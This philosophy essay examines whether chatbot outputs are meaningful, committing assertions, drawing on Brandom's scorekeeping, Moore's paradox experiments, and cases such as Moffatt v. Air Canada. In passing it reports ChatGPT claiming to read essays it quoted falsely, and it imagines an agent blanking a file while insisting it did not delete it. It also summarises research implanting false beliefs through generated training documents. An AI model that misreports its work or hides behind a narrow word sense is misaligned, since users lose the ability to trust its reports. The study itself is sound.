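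Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though everyone else can see the baseball bat and could interpret her sentence as true. If so, her intention must have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because any string could mean anything in some possible language. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car's luggage compartment in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety applies.

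These intentions needn't be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack even unconscious intentions of this kind. The software that prepares the text splits it into tokens chosen for efficiency rather than meaning, and the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans. If the network intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

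On this view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, and explains how we can learn from it. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you have to imagine Italy as a boot, but you learn where the town really is.

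Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They point out that critics of chatbots rely on the ordinary meaning of the output. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it was reading every word and quoted lines that weren't in the essays. We can call these claims false only if they mean what they appear to mean.

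Stone and Stojnić argue mainly from human mistakes. Suppose a trivia contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The contestant has said something false and loses the point, despite never intending to say "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word someone produces depends on which item the brain's language system selected, and that the word then has its conventional meaning.

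They think a language model selects words in a broadly similar way. During training, its vectors for "racket" when the word appears near "tennis" and "serve" move apart from those when it appears near "din" and "banging". A network starts with the same vector for "bat" whatever the word means, but later layers adjust that vector to the context. This also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that the network encodes "bat" in the same vector for every meaning.

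Sita's case doesn't decide between the two theories. She intended to talk about the animal and selected the word for the animal, so her sentence is false under both. The contestant's intention doesn't match the selected word, so the judgment that the contestant said something false favors Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, but that is a much weaker requirement than an intention about each ambiguous word.

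Pronouns are harder, since "she" can refer to many people and its dictionary definition doesn't determine which. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language do more to determine this than we notice. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when they know that the speaker meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intentions determined who "her" refers to, the sentence should sound fine.

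### Meaning copied from people

A different defense holds that a system's sentences inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the example of a page from a biography that blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody intended to make the copy.

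Language models also produce new sentences, so copying words isn't enough to explain how their outputs have meaning. A program that picks words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think each word would have a meaning but the sentence as a whole would not, just as it would not if wind had blown sand into that shape. But a program that takes real sentences and swaps the names might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of its source. They suggest that language models similarly preserve intelligibility, since they produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

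Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but completely different meanings. A network trained on the same strings, written by speakers of English\*, would have the same weights and outputs. They conclude that the network is sensitive to statistics rather than to intelligibility. This applies the swap of M1 and M2 to a whole language. But a photocopier would also treat a page of English\* exactly like a page of English, and the two copies would still mean different things because different people wrote the originals. The example shows that the network's workings don't determine what its sentences mean, and someone who thinks their meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text can accept that.

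New names are a more serious problem for inheritance. When asked to rename a historical figure and describe him, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the reference would be easy to explain if the model had intentions, as interpretationists may hold that it does. Stone and Stojnić answer that intentions aren't needed here either. If a friend wrote the same description while thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, it would still be about Robespierre, because he is the one it fits.

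The designers' intentions are another possible source of meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares a language model to a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display truths, and it does so when it works. This account suits the warehouse display well. For language models, Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same network, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences had meaning.

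Stone and Stojnić claim only that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its usual meaning when Anthropic's model Claude produces it. They leave open whether Claude means anything by it. They seem to have the best case, at least for ordinary sentences without unclear pronouns. Mallory draws a related distinction between the content of a network's internal states and the meaning of its text. A parrot's brain, for example, can represent things even if the parrot's words mean nothing.

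The interpretational reading may be right about the internal state behind "door 2 is locked", and that state may accurately record the sensor's output, but neither makes the English sentence on the screen true.

### Keeping score

A sentence can be meaningful without committing its speaker to anything. Someone who reads "the door is locked" aloud from a phrase book isn't claiming that any door is locked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion from normative ones, which hold that norms are essential to asserting. The best-known normative account in this debate comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Fenoglio (2026) applies it to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*.

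For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other people keep track of each speaker's commitments and whether the speaker is entitled to them, that is, has adequate grounds for them. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

| What happens | How the guard's score changes |
|---|---|
| The colleague says "Door 2 is locked" | The colleague is committed to this and to what follows from it, such as "Nobody can open door 2 without the key" |
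| The colleague adds "I tried the handle" | The colleague seems entitled to the claim |
| Somebody pushes door 2 open | The colleague has lost that entitlement and has to explain or withdraw the claim |
| The colleague says "I was wrong" | The guard removes the commitment |

The second commitment in the first row depends on what "locked" means. The colleague can't escape it by explaining afterward that "locked" meant "the sensor reads locked". Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give intentions much weight, deny that speakers can make a word mean whatever they like. If the colleague had explained this meaning beforehand, the guard would have recorded a different commitment. Scorekeeping therefore normally holds the dictionary fixed, as the representational reading does, unless the speaker announces an exception.

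Entitlement matters because other people rely on what they hear. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain what is wrong with claims stated more confidently than the evidence allows. Readers may use such a claim as a premise and draw further conclusions that the original speaker may never have to answer for.

### Fenoglio's argument

Fenoglio argues that a language model takes on no commitments, because conversation with one is lopsided in three ways:

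- Only the person decides whether an output is correct.
- Only people answer for the consequences of using it.
- An output counts for something only if people take it up.

On this view, when a model invents a court case, a reader who expected a justified claim has applied a standard that the text came with no guarantee of meeting. The output can be wrong, but the model hasn't made a mistake, because it made no commitment that it could fail to keep. A better world model wouldn't change this. Fenoglio regards it as a more elaborate object for people to interpret, much as adding detail to a map doesn't make the map responsible for its accuracy.

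One reply is that we can already hold models to what they say. If the guard tells a chatbot that door 2 opened when pushed, it will often withdraw the claim and correct others that depended on it. It can also point out when the guard's own statements conflict. This behavior looks like scorekeeping, but Fenoglio answers that producing the right pattern isn't the same as following a rule, and that the chatbot's objection has no standing until a person accepts or rejects it.

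The appeal to uptake is the weakest part of the argument. A new employee whose objections everyone ignores has still objected, and the others may owe that employee an answer. The difference between the employee and the chatbot more likely lies in Fenoglio's second condition, since the employee can lose a job or a reputation and can be made to put things right.

Developers can retrain a model when it makes errors, which might seem to be a penalty. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They argue that models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement, and that models tuned for correctness may pass it but fail the second.

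Being correctable may be part of accountability, but it isn't enough. Retraining a network makes some errors less likely, but so does recalibrating a thermometer, and nobody thinks of that as penalizing the thermometer. The guard who relied on the false message also can't retrain the network, and gets nothing when the developers do.

Fenoglio's conclusion also follows partly from how the question is set up. Fenoglio judges whether a system has commitments by its position in a practice of mutual assessment, and accepts that no behavior could pass this test. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) finds Brandom's approach useful for understanding language models, but nevertheless asks on what grounds they could count as rational agents. The answer may depend on institutions as much as on abilities. A company, for example, can make commitments because the law lets it own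 money that it could lose and have people act for it. If a legislature made similar arrangements for an AI system, the system might acquire commitments without any change to its network. Fenoglio leaves this possibility open. The argument gives good reason to think that improving a model won't by itself make the model accountable, but it doesn't show that no AI system could be accountable.

### Whether models accept the consequences

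Even if a model has no commitments, a guard who relies on it needs to know whether its outputs are consistent. A model that displays "door 2 is locked" but plans a route through door 2 without the key is unreliable on any theory of assertion.

One way to test what a system's statements commit it to is to ask for the same fact in two directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly, but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", though each answer follows from the other. Models could draw the reverse conclusion when the original statement was in the prompt, which makes it implausible that "mother" and "son" had unusual meanings for them. They had trouble retrieving the fact from one direction, which is a failure of knowledge. The figures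 describe a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

Researchers can also deliberately give a model a false belief and test how far it affects the model's other reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false claim: stating it in the prompt, editing the network's weights directly, and training the network on many generated documents that present it as true. They tested whether the model used the claim in related reasoning, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it. They also challenged the model about the claim and used probes to check whether its internal representation of the claim resembled that of genuine knowledge.

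Training a model on documents often implanted facts deeply, while prompting and direct editing didn't. After this training, the model treated an implanted fact much as it treated things it had learned normally. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

When a model applies a claim to related questions and maintains it when challenged, the claim behaves like a stable belief and is hard to explain away by reinterpreting a single word. But these implanted claims were false. The model could maintain them consistently without being entitled to them, since its only grounds were documents that researchers had made up. Consistency tests therefore cover the commitments in a scorekeeper's record but not the entitlements.

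### Saying what you don't believe

Asserting something normally commits the speaker to believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though it could be true. The usual explanation is that the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies this. The clash disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

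In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether language models understand this. They wrote sentences about 200 everyday facts and gave them to 12 models from four families: Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude. Each model judged whether a speaker who said the sentence made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than an ordinary one and more often than a flat contradiction such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order.

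The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks students to read a sentence from a worksheet and add their own comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table shows how much this changed the share of "yes, it makes sense" answers, in percentage points. The models answered both with and without writing out their reasoning first.

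| What Robin says | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence from the worksheet, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The sentence from the worksheet, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

"It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and the sentence should still sound absurd. Most models responded to the difference between reading and asserting, not just to the classroom setting. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning didn't make them more likely to accept it, so they hadn't just memorized one phrase.

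A second experiment tested how they reached these judgments. If a listener understands a sentence by considering who would say it, then

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s)$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in situation $s$ is to say sentence $u$, $P(s)$ is how likely the situation was to begin with, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener gives it after hearing the sentence. A listener who reasons this way should rule out any situation in which a speaker would never say the sentence.

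In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that the side gate is closed, but Robin still believes it is open. When asked what Robin could say, the models chose only "The side gate is not closed". When asked who might say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they included Robin in this situation. Their answer as listeners doesn't match their answer as speakers, and having them reason in writing made such mismatches more common. The listener answer isn't wrong in itself, since some philosophers think a person could sensibly say such a thing, for example someone who has seen the safety reports on a glass walkway and still can't believe it will hold.

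The models' written reasoning suggests why. Models in the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models learned the paradox as "a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". All the questions were about Robin, so the experiment doesn't test whether models apply the requirement to their own statements. But it shows that a model can describe the rules of assertion correctly without using them to work out what a speaker must believe. That is a good reason not to treat a model's knowledge of the rules as evidence that it follows them.

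### How the law assigns responsibility

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the question of why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. A passenger who misses a flight because of a false announcement may not care about the answer, because they would complain to the airport or the airline either way.

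In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took much the same view. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

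The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

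The tribunal took the chatbot's sentences in their ordinary sense, found them misleading, and asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It did not need to decide what the chatbot intended or what its internal states represented. It found negligent misrepresentation, so the airline paid for giving wrong information rather than for breaking a promise.

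Later laws also prevent companies from shifting responsibility to their software. Under a Utah law that took effect in May 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

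But courts don't hold companies to every sentence their systems produce. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. A scorekeeper would reason similarly about a speaker who had admitted to guessing. Such a speaker's words keep their ordinary meaning, but listeners have less reason to rely on them.

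*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the use of chatbots leaves a responsibility gap even when the company answers for its chatbot, because the commitments people make in speech are to one another. If a friend breaks a promise to you, you have a complaint against that friend. Compensation from a company replaces what you lost, but it doesn't make the chatbot someone who made you a promise. Holding the company responsible still seems sensible, since it can test the system, change it and pay for its errors.

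### "I will not delete the file"

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, and it replies, "I will not delete the file." This sentence can be a prediction or a promise. If the file is gone the next day, the agent has made a false prediction or broken a promise, and if it was a promise, somebody owes the user an explanation. Etchemendy's two readings affect what would count as deleting the file, but they don't settle whether the sentence is a prediction or a promise.

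On the representational reading, "delete" has its usual meaning, and the sentence is about a future in which the file and its contents are still there. On the interpretational reading, "delete" as the system uses it might mean something narrower, such as running the computer's delete command. The agent could then replace the contents with a blank page, and the sentence would still be true in that narrower sense.

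| What the agent does | "Delete" in its usual meaning | "Delete" as running the delete command |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the delete command on the file | Statement false | Statement false |
| Replaces the contents with a blank page | Statement false, as most users would understand it | Statement true |
| Moves the file to another folder | Statement true | Statement true |

As with door 2, the right fix depends on what the agent meant by "delete". If it used the word in the usual way, the developers need to find out why its behavior changed. If it used the narrow sense, they have to change how it uses the word. Asking "Would replacing the contents count as deleting the file?" before the work starts can reveal which sense the agent is using. The answer also becomes part of the conversation, so the user can check the agent's later statements against it.

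For the user, whether the assurance failed should depend on its public meaning. A person who wiped a file and then explained that it still existed under the same name would have broken the promise, or at best kept it dishonestly. If a company supplies the agent to customers, a court would probably also start with how a reasonable customer would understand the words, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case.

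The word "I" raises a problem that "door 2 is locked" didn't, because "I" might refer to the agent in this conversation, every copy of the model, or the product the company sells. If a second copy with no record of the conversation deletes the file the next morning, it is hard to say whether the copy that gave the assurance has broken it. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot uses "I" because its training text is full of first-person language, and that echoing this language doesn't give it beliefs about itself. It also argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing needed to apologize. A promise seems to require at least as much, since whoever makes it must still exist when it is time to keep it.

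A user can avoid depending on any of this by making the file read-only and keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. These steps protect the contents from deletion and overwriting, whichever one the agent calls "deleting" and whichever copy of the model does it.
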